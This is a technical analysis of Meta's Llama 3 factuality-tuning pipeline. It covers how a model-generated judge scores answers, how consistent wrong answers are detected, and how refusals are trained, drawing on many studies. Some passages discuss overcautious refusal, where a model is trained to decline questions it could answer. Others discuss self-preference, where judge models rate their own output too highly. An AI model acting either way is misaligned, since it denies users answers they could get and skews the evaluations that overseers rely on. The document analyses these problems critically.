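Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a language model judge responses. Experts marked 1,200 model responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and several language models judged the same responses. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement with the experts in choosing the correct one of two responses fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. With references written by experts,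 even a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

The quality of the reference is therefore crucial. The researchers found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were wrong or badly reasoned. Meta avoids this particular risk because its reference is existing text, not an answer that Llama 3 produced from memory. But a false snippet may be worse than no snippet. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

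Newer models show the same dependence. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) asked 755 questions about a type of solar cell and computed the true answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Three judges then graded 4,530 answers. The table shows each judge's kappa against the computed answers.

| Judge | With the answer key | With retrieved passages | With neither |
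|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

The passages hardly helped Claude because many of the questions asked for a count or a median across many papers, which eight passages cannot supply. Meta's snippet is a much better reference, provided the question can be answered from it. It is still less direct than an answer key, since the judge has to find the relevant sentence before comparing it with the answer. The two smaller judges made many mistakes even when given the answer key. Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of correct ones.

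References also make judges agree more often on tasks where quality is partly a matter of opinion. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open models agreed 81.4% of the time with a reference and 76.6% without one.

### How accurate a Llama judge is

Meta published no accuracy figures for the judge in its factuality pipeline. The closest evidence comes from HalluLens, where Llama 3.1 70B graded short answers to questions made from Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 95.56% in judging whether an answer was correct and 96.67% in judging whether a model had declined to answer. These percentages would fit a sample as small as 90 answers, with 86 right judgments on the first task and 87 on the second. If the sample was that small, the true accuracy on correctness could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

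The reference answers add some error of their own, as 97.2% of them were correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of verdicts that rest on both a correct reference and a correct comparison is

$$0.972 \times 0.9556 \approx 0.93$$

The remaining verdicts, about 7 in 100, involve some error. The importance of this for Meta depends on the rule in step 6, which applies to several answers together.

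The figures only partly apply to Llama 3. The HalluLens judge compared each answer with a word or phrase that the model had already extracted from the passage, whereas Meta's judge worked from the original text. Detecting a refusal is also easier than scoring informativeness, because a response can avoid the question without refusing to answer. However, Meta's judge may have been the 405-billion-parameter model, which is stronger than the HalluLens judge.

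A factuality judge could also make most of its mistakes on obscure or complicated questions, where the knowledge probe is most likely to find gaps, and its average accuracy would not show this. Meta had a similar problem when it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score coding examples for correctness and style. It at first kept only examples with perfect scores, but the model's benchmark results got worse because this removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest ones until they passed.

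### One model in three roles

Llama 3 writes the question, answers it and grades the answers, so it could make the same mistake when answering and grading. For example, if the snippet says a lighthouse opened in 1887 but the model learned 1872 in training, 1872 could influence the grading as well as the answer, even though the grading prompt includes the snippet.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how well model judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. They replaced true reference answers with false ones and told 13 models, including three from the Llama family, to grade by the reference. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 64.2% when the false reference was a random name or term of the same type, and from 96.3% to 92.8% when it was plausible. Judges often rejected answers that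 matched the false reference exactly. On the same questions, GPT-5 lost less than three points in either case.

A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the random replacements only from 37.3 to 22.5 points, and asking it to reason step by step raised the drop to 40.3.

If a snippet gives the wrong year, Llama 3 may judge the answer using its existing knowledge of the correct year instead of the snippet. This would sometimes prevent a true answer from being marked wrong, but it would also make the standard of correctness unpredictable, because the judge would follow some snippets and disregard others.

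The more common case in Meta's procedure is a true snippet and a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues also looked at questions the judges got wrong, and found that judges graded about equally well whether the reference was the original answer or their own mistaken one. A wrong guess in step 3 should therefore seldom stop Llama 3 from following the snippet in step 4. The conflict was worst with well-known names and long-settled facts, which are also the ones a model is least likely to get wrong.

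Another possible problem is self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated them into English and graded the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first. Claude Opus 4 placed itself 0.55 ranks higher than the other two models placed it, but this advantage fell to 0.09 ranks when an independent metric did the grading. Models therefore showed more bias when they both wrote and graded the test than when they only wrote it. *Silencer* (2025) reports a similar bias in mathematics and language-understanding tests that models generated for themselves.

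These experiments are only loosely analogous, because the judges in the translation study had no reference to compare with. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when judges from two model families followed a fixed rubric, and each family scored the other's answers slightly higher than its own. The study used only one model per family, so it cannot rule out the bias in general. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) shows that ordinary error can look like self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it, so a fair test compares how it judges its own wrong answers and similar ones from another model.

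Meta's procedure doesn't rank competing answers, so self-preference could only lead the judge to accept some wrong answers, which the model would then go on giving. The snippet should limit this as a rubric would, at least for short answers such as a year.

Bias can also enter when the model writes the question. Xu and colleagues found that models asked to produce a text together with its translation wrote texts that were easier for them to translate. Llama 3 might likewise ask about the most familiar fact in a snippet, which would leave the gaps in its knowledge untested. Bang and colleagues had a related problem when they asked models about things that do not exist. Results varied with the model that invented the names, so they used three models from different companies to invent them.

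Only step 3 has to use the model in training, because the purpose is to find out what that model can recall. Another model could write the questions, as in Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite, and grade the answers. A judge from another developer would be less likely to share Llama 3's mistakes, although models trained on much the same web pages will have some mistakes in common.

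## Informative answers that are consistently wrong

Step 4 of Meta's procedure scores answers for correctness, and step 5 scores them for informativeness. Selecting answers only because they scored as incorrect would include too many, since an answer can fail to match the snippet without claiming anything false. For example, a model might reply "I'm not sure" or "Records from that period are patchy" when asked when the invented Orrin Point lighthouse went into service (1887, according to its snippet). Both replies are incorrect because they don't give the year, but neither is a confident error.

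### What makes an answer informative

Meta doesn't define "informative". *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an earlier benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. The benchmark scores both properties because a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

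For the lighthouse question, correctness and informativeness combine like this:

| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "1887." | "It went into service after a storm destroyed the old wooden tower." |
| Incorrect | "1872." | "I'm not sure." |

Only informative wrong answers, such as "1872", count towards a refusal in step 6. Lin and colleagues would count "I'm not sure" as true because it asserts nothing false. By that standard, the correctness check would already keep it out of step 6, making step 5 largely redundant. The inclusion of step 5 therefore suggests that Meta's judge marks an answer incorrect whenever it lacks the fact in the snippet, although Meta does not say so.

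Many answers are harder to classify as informative or uninformative. Lin and colleagues gave each answer a label with a fixed informativeness score between 0 and 1. The table shows how their labels apply to answers about the lighthouse.

| Answer | Label | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| "1887." | Short answer | 0.9 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1887." | Qualified | 0.7 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1872." | Qualified | 0.7 |
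| "The wooden tower before it opened in 1851." | Related answer | 0.5 |
| "The lighthouse stands on Orrin Point, a headland known for its storms." | Sidestep | 0.2 |
| "I don't know." | No comment on an answerable question | 0.1 |

A hedged right answer is informative and correct, so it doesn't count towards a refusal, but a hedged wrong answer does, even though the model has admitted some doubt. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a grading prompt that treats hedges the same way. Its three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) combine Meta's steps 4 and 5. When the model is asked for Barack Obama's children, naming only Malia is incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting to being unsure about the other child is "not attempted". Counting hedged errors towards a refusal fits Meta's aim of having the model decline questions it is unsure about.

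An automatic judge may rate a long answer as informative even when it misses the question. Lin and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 to judge informativeness and found that it was strongly biased towards calling longer answers informative. On answers written in the style of a blog post, it agreed with human evaluators 86.2% of the time, slightly less than the 87.0% it would have reached by calling every answer informative. With the same bias, Llama 3 could mistake a rambling evasion for a confident error, though its bias may be smaller because it is a much stronger model.

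An answer that is already "I don't know" is the easiest case. The instructions for human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) also class it as uninformative, along with any entirely off-topic answer. Lin and colleagues make an exception for questions nobody can answer. For example, "I have no comment" scores 1 when the question is who won the 2032 US presidential election. Meta's questions should all be answerable from the snippet, so the exception would apply only to badly written ones.

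Correct answers can also vary in detail. *InFact* (2025) uses the example of Obama's birthplace, for which the name of the hospital, Honolulu and the United States are all correct answers. Similarly, "in the nineteenth century" is a correct but imprecise date for the lighthouse. It is still informative because it narrows down the date, so if a strict judge marked it wrong, it would count towards a refusal.

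### Patterns across several answers

Meta's condition applies to a set of answers to the same question. With four answers, the main patterns look like this:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 1887, 1887, 1887, 1887 |
| Mixed | 1887, 1872, 1887, 1891 |
| Consistently wrong and informative | 1872, 1891, 1872, 1869 |
| Mostly uninformative | "I'm not sure", "I don't know", 1872, "I can't say" |

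Some sets fall between these patterns, such as two wrong dates and two admissions of ignorance.

Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions similarly. Their HighlyKnown category roughly matches "consistently correct", while MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown cover mixed results. Unknown covers the other two patterns because the study did not score informativeness. Unknown questions made up 36% of their data but only 15.8% of Kaplan and colleagues' data, so the number of questions that a rule like Meta's selects will depend heavily on the model and the questions.

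### Two meanings of "consistently"

A model that is consistently wrong may give the same wrong year, such as 1872, every time, or a different wrong year each time. Repetition suggests an ingrained error, perhaps learned from a false statement in the training data, while variation suggests guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* makes much the same distinction. It uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and treats errors learned from false training data separately.

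The score that Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calls the collision index can tell the two apart. It is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from those a model gave to a question, are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n_a* is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. In the lighthouse example, 1872 appears twice among four wrong answers, so the index is (2 × 1)/(4 × 3), or about 0.17. If all four answers were 1872, the index would be 1.

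The pipeline produces refusals when the model's answers are, in Meta's words, "consistently informative and incorrect across the generations". "Consistently" describes the scores for informativeness and correctness, and no published step compares the answers with one another. The most natural reading is therefore that every answer must be scored informative and incorrect, whether or not the answers agree. The procedure would then produce refusals both when the model repeats one wrong answer and when it guesses a different wrong answer each time.

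Consistently wrong answers are common enough to matter. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They tested nine Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

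Some of these errors may be popular misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA*, GPT-3 answered that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, and gave the same answer when the question was reworded. But shared misconceptions do not seem to explain most of the errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Meta's judge compares answers with the snippet, so it can catch "1872" even if the model never gives another answer. Methods that check only whether a model's answers agree have trouble with consistent errors, because a repeated error looks like knowledge. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Tan and colleagues tested how well it separated right answers from wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On science questions, it scored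 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for consistent ones.

Consistently wrong answers may be more common in models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, each with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. The benchmarks covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to recalling facts such as dates.

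### How the number of answers changes the result

Meta does not disclose how many answers it sampled per question, how random the sampling was, or how many answers had to fail. The 10 to 30 outputs per prompt it reports are for rejection sampling, a different step.

A simple model shows why these settings matter. Suppose Llama 3 answers a question *n* times, each time independently and with the same probability *p* of being right. Suppose also that it always names a year and that the judge makes no mistakes. The probability that all *n* answers are wrong is then

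$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one answer is right | All 5 wrong | All 10 wrong | All 30 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost never |

A question that the model gets right one time in ten will more often than not meet the condition for a refusal with five answers, but almost never with 30. The number of answers therefore sets an implicit threshold for accuracy. A question has an even chance of meeting the condition when *p*, the chance that an answer is correct, is about 13% for five answers, 7% for ten and 2% for 30. Sampling more answers is not always better, because it also makes questions that the model nearly always gets wrong less likely to meet the condition.

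The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changes *p*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers 1872 with probability 60%, 1887 (the correct answer) with probability 30% and 1891 with probability 10%. If each year is sampled as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The chance of the correct answer falls to about 20%, and the chance that ten answers are all wrong rises from 3% to 11%. At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time, so ten answers are no more useful than one. Meta tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and settled on 0.6 in another part of post-training, rejection sampling for languages other than English. It does not say whether it used similar values for the knowledge probe.

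The model may also decline some of the time. If it does so with probability *u*, the chance that all *n* answers are both informative and wrong becomes

$$(1-p-u)^n$$

Suppose the model never gets a question right and declines it one time in five. The chance that ten responses are all informative and wrong is only 11% (0.8^10), so a rule that requires this would usually miss the question, and the model could keep giving a confident wrong answer four times out of five.

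### Judge errors and less strict rules

A strict rule is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose Meta's judge accepts 4.44% of wrong answers, which was the overall error rate on correctness of the judge in Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark. This is an assumption, because the overall rate includes right answers that the HalluLens judge rejected. If the mistakes of Meta's judge are independent, the probability that it rejects all ten answers to a question the model always gets wrong is

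$$0.9556^{10} \approx 0.635$$

The rule would therefore miss more than a third of these questions. If the judge also mislabeled 3.33% of these answers as uninformative, matching the HalluLens judge's error rate for detecting refusals, only 45% of the questions would meet the condition.

It is reasonable to assume that the model's answers are independent if it draws each one separately from the same prompt, but less reasonable to assume this of the judge's verdicts. If the model repeats the same wrong answer, such as "1872", a judge that accepts it once will probably accept it again. If the judge always gave the same verdict for a given question, it would reject all ten answers to 95.56% of such questions, not 63.5%. The lower figure fits better when the model is guessing, because the judge then sees a variety of wrong years.

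A less strict rule would allow some mistakes. The table compares three rules for ten answers, and only its first row includes the 4.44% judge error.

| Chance that one answer is right | All ten wrong | At least nine wrong | At least six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, with judge error | 63.5% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 38% |
| 70% | Under 0.001% | 0.01% | 5% |

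The majority rule, which requires at least six wrong answers out of ten, is hardly affected by judge error, but it would turn many questions the model partly knows into refusals. "Consistently" also suggests a stricter threshold than a majority. Requiring nine wrong answers out of ten is a sensible compromise, since it allows one mistake by the judge and still avoids refusals for most questions that the model gets right 30% of the time.

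A majority rule can even select a question that the model answers correctly at temperature zero. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1887, with probability 40% and 1872, 1891 and 1869 with probability 20% each. At temperature zero it would answer 1887, its most probable answer. But at least six of ten random answers will be wrong 63% of the time, while all ten will be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

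## Whether repeated wrong answers show that the model does not know

Meta infers from Llama 3's failed answers that the model does not know the correct one, however many answers must fail before step 6. "Does not know" can mean four things. The examples here use an invented lighthouse, Orrin Point, which opened in 1887.

| | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The training text gives the year 1887 | Search the training text |
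| Storage | The model's parameters hold the year in some form | Show the model the original passage up to the date, or examine its activations |
| Recall | The model answers "1887" when asked in a particular way | Ask the question |
| Self-knowledge | The model can tell whether its answer will be right | Compare the questions it declines with those it would get wrong |

The pipeline takes each question from a snippet of pretraining data, so the model has been trained on text containing the answer but may not have learned it. Repeated wrong answers show that the model fails to recall the answer when asked that question, but the answer may still be stored in it. If the wrong answers are also confident, the model either cannot predict that it will fail or does not use that prediction when it answers.

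### From exposure to recall

When a model's training data is public, researchers can measure how often exposure to an answer leads to recall. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models trained on about 97 million educational web pages. They searched those pages for the answers to 14,180 questions from two standard datasets, and found answers to 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD.

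The best nanochat model, with 2.2 billion parameters, correctly answered only 28% of these Natural Questions items and 23% of the SQuAD ones when it wasn't given the text. Still, models rarely answered correctly without earlier exposure to the answer. A slightly smaller model got 19.6% and 11.4% of the questions exactly right when the pages contained the answer, but only 0.8% and 1.5% when the search found no answer in them. The larger models were also more than twice as accurate on answers found in more than 50 documents as on those found in one to five.

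Some of the failures came from poor reading comprehension rather than poor memory. When Gu and colleagues put the relevant training passage in the prompt, the best model still answered only 53% and 59% correctly. Llama 3 405B is nearly 200 times larger than that model and should be far better at both reading comprehension and recall.

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) did a similar search in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, using trivia questions and Pythia-12B, an older open model. They also examined a rule from earlier research that labels a question unanswerable unless the model always gets it right. The training data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions that this rule labelled unanswerable, the same share as for all their test questions (10,672 of 11,266). The label therefore seems to have given almost no information about whether the answer was in the training data.

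The rule is much looser than Meta's, because a single wrong answer triggers it. But a stricter rule would not change the point about exposure. In Meta's procedure the corresponding figure is 100% by design, provided the snippet contains the answer.

### Stored facts that a model never produces

A model can hold information about a fact that its answers don't reveal. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers, the amount of knowledge is

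$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the test paired each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma would generate them put "BMW" first and only three pairs in the right order, so *K*, the share of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. A small classifier that used Gemma's activations as input put all eight in the right order.

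The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The researchers compared the classifier with scores based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability that the model would call a proposed answer true. On average across three models, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the best of these scores.

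For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with only wrong samples. Even 1,000 wrong answers therefore do not show that the model doesn't know a fact.

The gap was only 14% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because it was good at judging proposed answers when asked whether they were true, not because it could usually produce the answers it had stored. When the researchers let the classifier choose among Llama's sampled answers, it chose correctly for 25.4% of questions, and this rose to 34.5% when they added the right answer to the list. For Gemma, the figure rose less, from 23.7% to 27.6%.

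However, ranking is a lenient test of knowledge because the classifier picks from a list that contains the correct answer, and users who ask open questions don't provide such a list.

### Five profiles of a fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only a model's outputs to test whether it had stored a fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and showed each model the article up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. For the lighthouse, it might see "The Orrin Point lighthouse went into service in October" and have to supply the year. A fact counted as stored if, in eight attempts at either task, most of the model's gradable answers were right.

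A fact counted as known only if a model answered each of four closed-book questions correctly in a majority of attempts. Two questions asked for the item that comes later in the text ("Who designed the Orrin Point lighthouse?") and two asked in reverse ("Which lighthouse did Margaret Teale design?"). The models answered the questions both directly and after writing out intermediate text ("thinking"). Each fact fell into one of five profiles based on the results.

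| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in late 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Rare facts were mostly stored but harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. However, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

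These figures overstate the problem for Meta's procedure. A fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions, which widens the gap between the two. Much of the difficulty also came from the reverse questions, on which GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts, compared with 82.9% on the forward questions. A model that answers a question correctly three times in eight fails the majority test but would not be "consistently" wrong in Meta's sense.

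Smaller models are also missing more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues did not test any Llama model, so it is unclear how many of Llama 3's consistent errors come from missing facts and how many from inaccessible ones. Meta could have found out by running the same test, since it already had the snippets.

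### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped the models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. If thinking worked mainly by helping the models guess, it should have helped more with the facts that were not stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the same effect by switching thinking on and off in three models. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share throughout, nearly doubling it for Qwen3-32B on one set of hard factual questions. A model that fails to give the right answer in 100 attempts without thinking can therefore sometimes give it with thinking.

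Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on the hard questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler ones. The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. When they listed the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with thinking switched off, they recovered most of the improvement.

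Thinking before answering is not always reliable. If the model invented a related fact while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models do not do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

### Whether a model can tell that it will fail

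A model with perfect self-knowledge would decline the questions it was going to get wrong and answer the rest. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured how close models come to this. They let a model decline questions, then made it answer the ones it had declined. They used both rounds to estimate the Refusal Index, a rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 if there is no relation.

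Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.52 on the short Wikipedia questions from HalluLens, and five open models averaged 0.48. The models' refusals were therefore informative about their errors but far from accurate. Instructions to be more cautious changed how often the models declined to answer, but usually had little effect on the index. A more cautious model also declined many questions it would have answered correctly.

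Other ways of detecting a model's ignorance can give conflicting results. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on multiple-choice questions. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, and another is to add "none of the above" to the options. With Mistral 7B, these two gave the same result on 54% of questions in one dataset and only 7% in another.

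Agreement of 7% means that one method flagged nearly every question the other did not. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the methods' very different rates of flagging, so much of the disagreement may come from badly set thresholds. But individual methods were also unstable. The researchers tested the confidence method on Llama 3.1 8B before and after shuffling the answer options, and of the questions it flagged in either version, it flagged only 20% in both.

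Unlike Meta's procedure, the six methods estimate whether the model knows an answer without access to the correct one. Meta's judge checks the model's answers against a snippet, which makes the procedure a more direct test of recall. The judge's verdict could still change with the prompt, because a prompt's example questions can affect whether a model recalls a fact.

### Teaching refusals for facts the model holds

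These results support the objection that Meta's procedure may teach Llama 3 to say "I don't know" about facts it has stored. The objection is strongest under Kusuma and colleagues' definition of honesty, by which a model should give the answer whenever a training document contains it and decline only when none does. By that standard, every refusal that Meta's procedure teaches is a mistake unless the question or the snippet was faulty.

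The best reply is that a user gains nothing from knowledge the model cannot produce. Someone who asks when the lighthouse opened will get 1872 or 1891, even if a classifier could have found the correct year, 1887, in the activations. "I don't know" is more useful than either wrong year because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

Whether an answer appeared in the training data is also a poor basis for deciding when a model should decline, because the model may be unable to detect this. Pythia's output probabilities were almost the same for questions with and without an answer in its training data. Fine-tuning it to answer the first kind and decline the second helped little, and it still rarely declined when it should have. The test is not conclusive, because fewer than 5% of the training examples called for a refusal, but it suggests that labels based on what a model can recall, like Meta's,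 are easier to learn from.

The reply works for a user who asks the same question in the same conditions as step 3. It is weaker when the conditions differ, most importantly when the model has a search tool. A model that can look up the lighthouse should do so, and a habit of saying "I don't know" could stop it from trying. Even without further training, Pythia's combined score for precision and recall rose from 30.8 to 40.0 when it received retrieved training documents. Refusal training can take retrieval into account. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training examples that include helpful or unhelpful retrieved text, with a refusal as the target only if the model lacks the answer in that situation.

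A similar problem arises if a developer generates refusals from a model's immediate answers and users then run the model with thinking switched on, because some of those refusals will be for questions it can now answer. The recovery rate of 40% to 65% suggests that these could be a large share of the refusals, although questions that a model gets wrong every time are probably harder to recover than average.

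Offering a model possible answers helps it more than rewording the question. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed the source's wording closely and more natural rephrasings, so rewording alone should rarely turn a consistent failure into a correct answer. Reverse questions were harder than forward ones when the models had to produce the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from a list. A user who asks whether the lighthouse opened in 1887 or 1891 might therefore get a correct answer from a model that cannot supply the year without options. Training the model to refuse the open question would do harm if it also made the model refuse this one.

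A developer could reduce these problems by retesting the model on each question before writing a refusal. If the model finds the answer after thinking, the training example could show it thinking first. If it has a search tool, the example could show it searching. Meta's published steps don't include a retest of this kind.

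## What the model is trained to say

After step 5 of Meta's procedure, each question has a set of scored answers. Fine-tuning also needs a target, the reply the model learns to give. Meta specifies a target for only one pattern of answers. The example in the table is the fictional Orrin Point lighthouse, which opened in 1887.

| Sampled answers | Target Meta states | Other plausible targets |
|---|---|---|
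| 1872, 1891, 1872, 1869 | A refusal written by Llama 3 | |
| 1887, 1887, 1887, 1887 | None | One of the correct answers |
| 1887, 1872, 1887, 1891 | None | A correct answer, or no training example |
| "I'm not sure", "I don't know", 1872, "I can't say" | None | A refusal, or no training example |

### Why Meta probably kept correct answers

Two statements near the published steps suggest that Meta kept consistently correct answers as targets, although the steps themselves don't include this. Meta wanted the model to answer questions it has knowledge about, which refusals alone cannot teach. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes the data as aligning the model's output with "subsets of factual data present in the pre-training data", which would be an odd description of a dataset that contained only refusals.

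The way SFT works is another reason. Let *r*(*q*) be the probability that the model refuses question *q*. If every target is a refusal, and if we ignore the exact wording, the training error is the average of

$$-\log r(q)$$

If every training target is a refusal, the error reaches its minimum of zero when the model refuses every question, because no example penalizes it for refusing a question it could have answered. If half the targets are answers, a model that treats all questions alike does best by refusing half the time, which gives an average error of log 2, or about 0.69. To get below that, it has to distinguish the questions that call for a refusal from those that don't.

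*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on a dataset with no refusals, made up of correct answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 6.0% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 7B declined 32.5%. Afterwards, neither model declined any. A dataset of refusals alone could plausibly make a model decline every question.

However, the rest of Meta's SFT data contained ordinary questions and answers, which would have discouraged blanket refusal to some extent. The inference that Meta kept correct answers is therefore reasonable but not certain.

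If Meta did keep them, it could have trained the model on either the model's own answer or one written from the snippet. The model's own answer is safer because the snippet may contain details the model hasn't learned. For example, if the model can give only the year 1887 and the snippet says "October 1887", an answer written from the snippet would train the model to state a month it hasn't learned.

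When only some of the model's answers to a question are correct, Meta could train it on a correct answer or on a refusal. A correct answer would strengthen a fact the model can sometimes recall, and Gekhman and colleagues got their best accuracy from facts of this kind. A refusal would teach the model not to answer questions it can sometimes get right. When most of the answers are uninformative, "I'm not sure" would be a good target but a vague remark about the topic would not, so Meta would have needed to separate honest refusals from evasions.

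### The rules Microsoft published for Phi-4

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, December 2024) describes a similar method and is more explicit about the targets. It explains how Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained to decline questions that were too hard for it. Without this training, the model almost never declined such questions. Asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. The approach resembles Meta's principle in using pretraining to teach the model as much as possible and post-training to teach it the limits of its knowledge.

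They started with trivia questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and ran Phi-4 several times on each one to estimate how often it was right. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, a bogus version of the question that nobody could answer, and a refusal for the bogus version. These rules determined the training data:

| Stage | Condition | What Phi-4 learns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Phi-4 is usually right | Give the correct answer |
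| SFT | Phi-4 is usually wrong | Refuse |
| SFT | The question is bogus | Refuse |
| DPO | Phi-4 is sometimes right | Prefer the correct answer to a refusal |
| DPO | Phi-4 is sometimes wrong | Prefer a refusal to a wrong answer |

Unlike Meta's published steps, Phi-4's rules cover questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. If Phi-4 gets a question right four times in ten, it is usually wrong, so SFT teaches it to refuse. DPO then teaches it to prefer the correct answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a wrong answer. Abdin and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "usually", so it is unclear how they treated questions near 50%.

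The DPO examples used only the first five tokens of each reply, probably because the opening words show whether a model will answer or decline. This could make the training contradictory on mixed questions. If the right and wrong answers both begin "It went into service in", one pair teaches the model to prefer that opening to a refusal, and the other teaches it to prefer the refusal.

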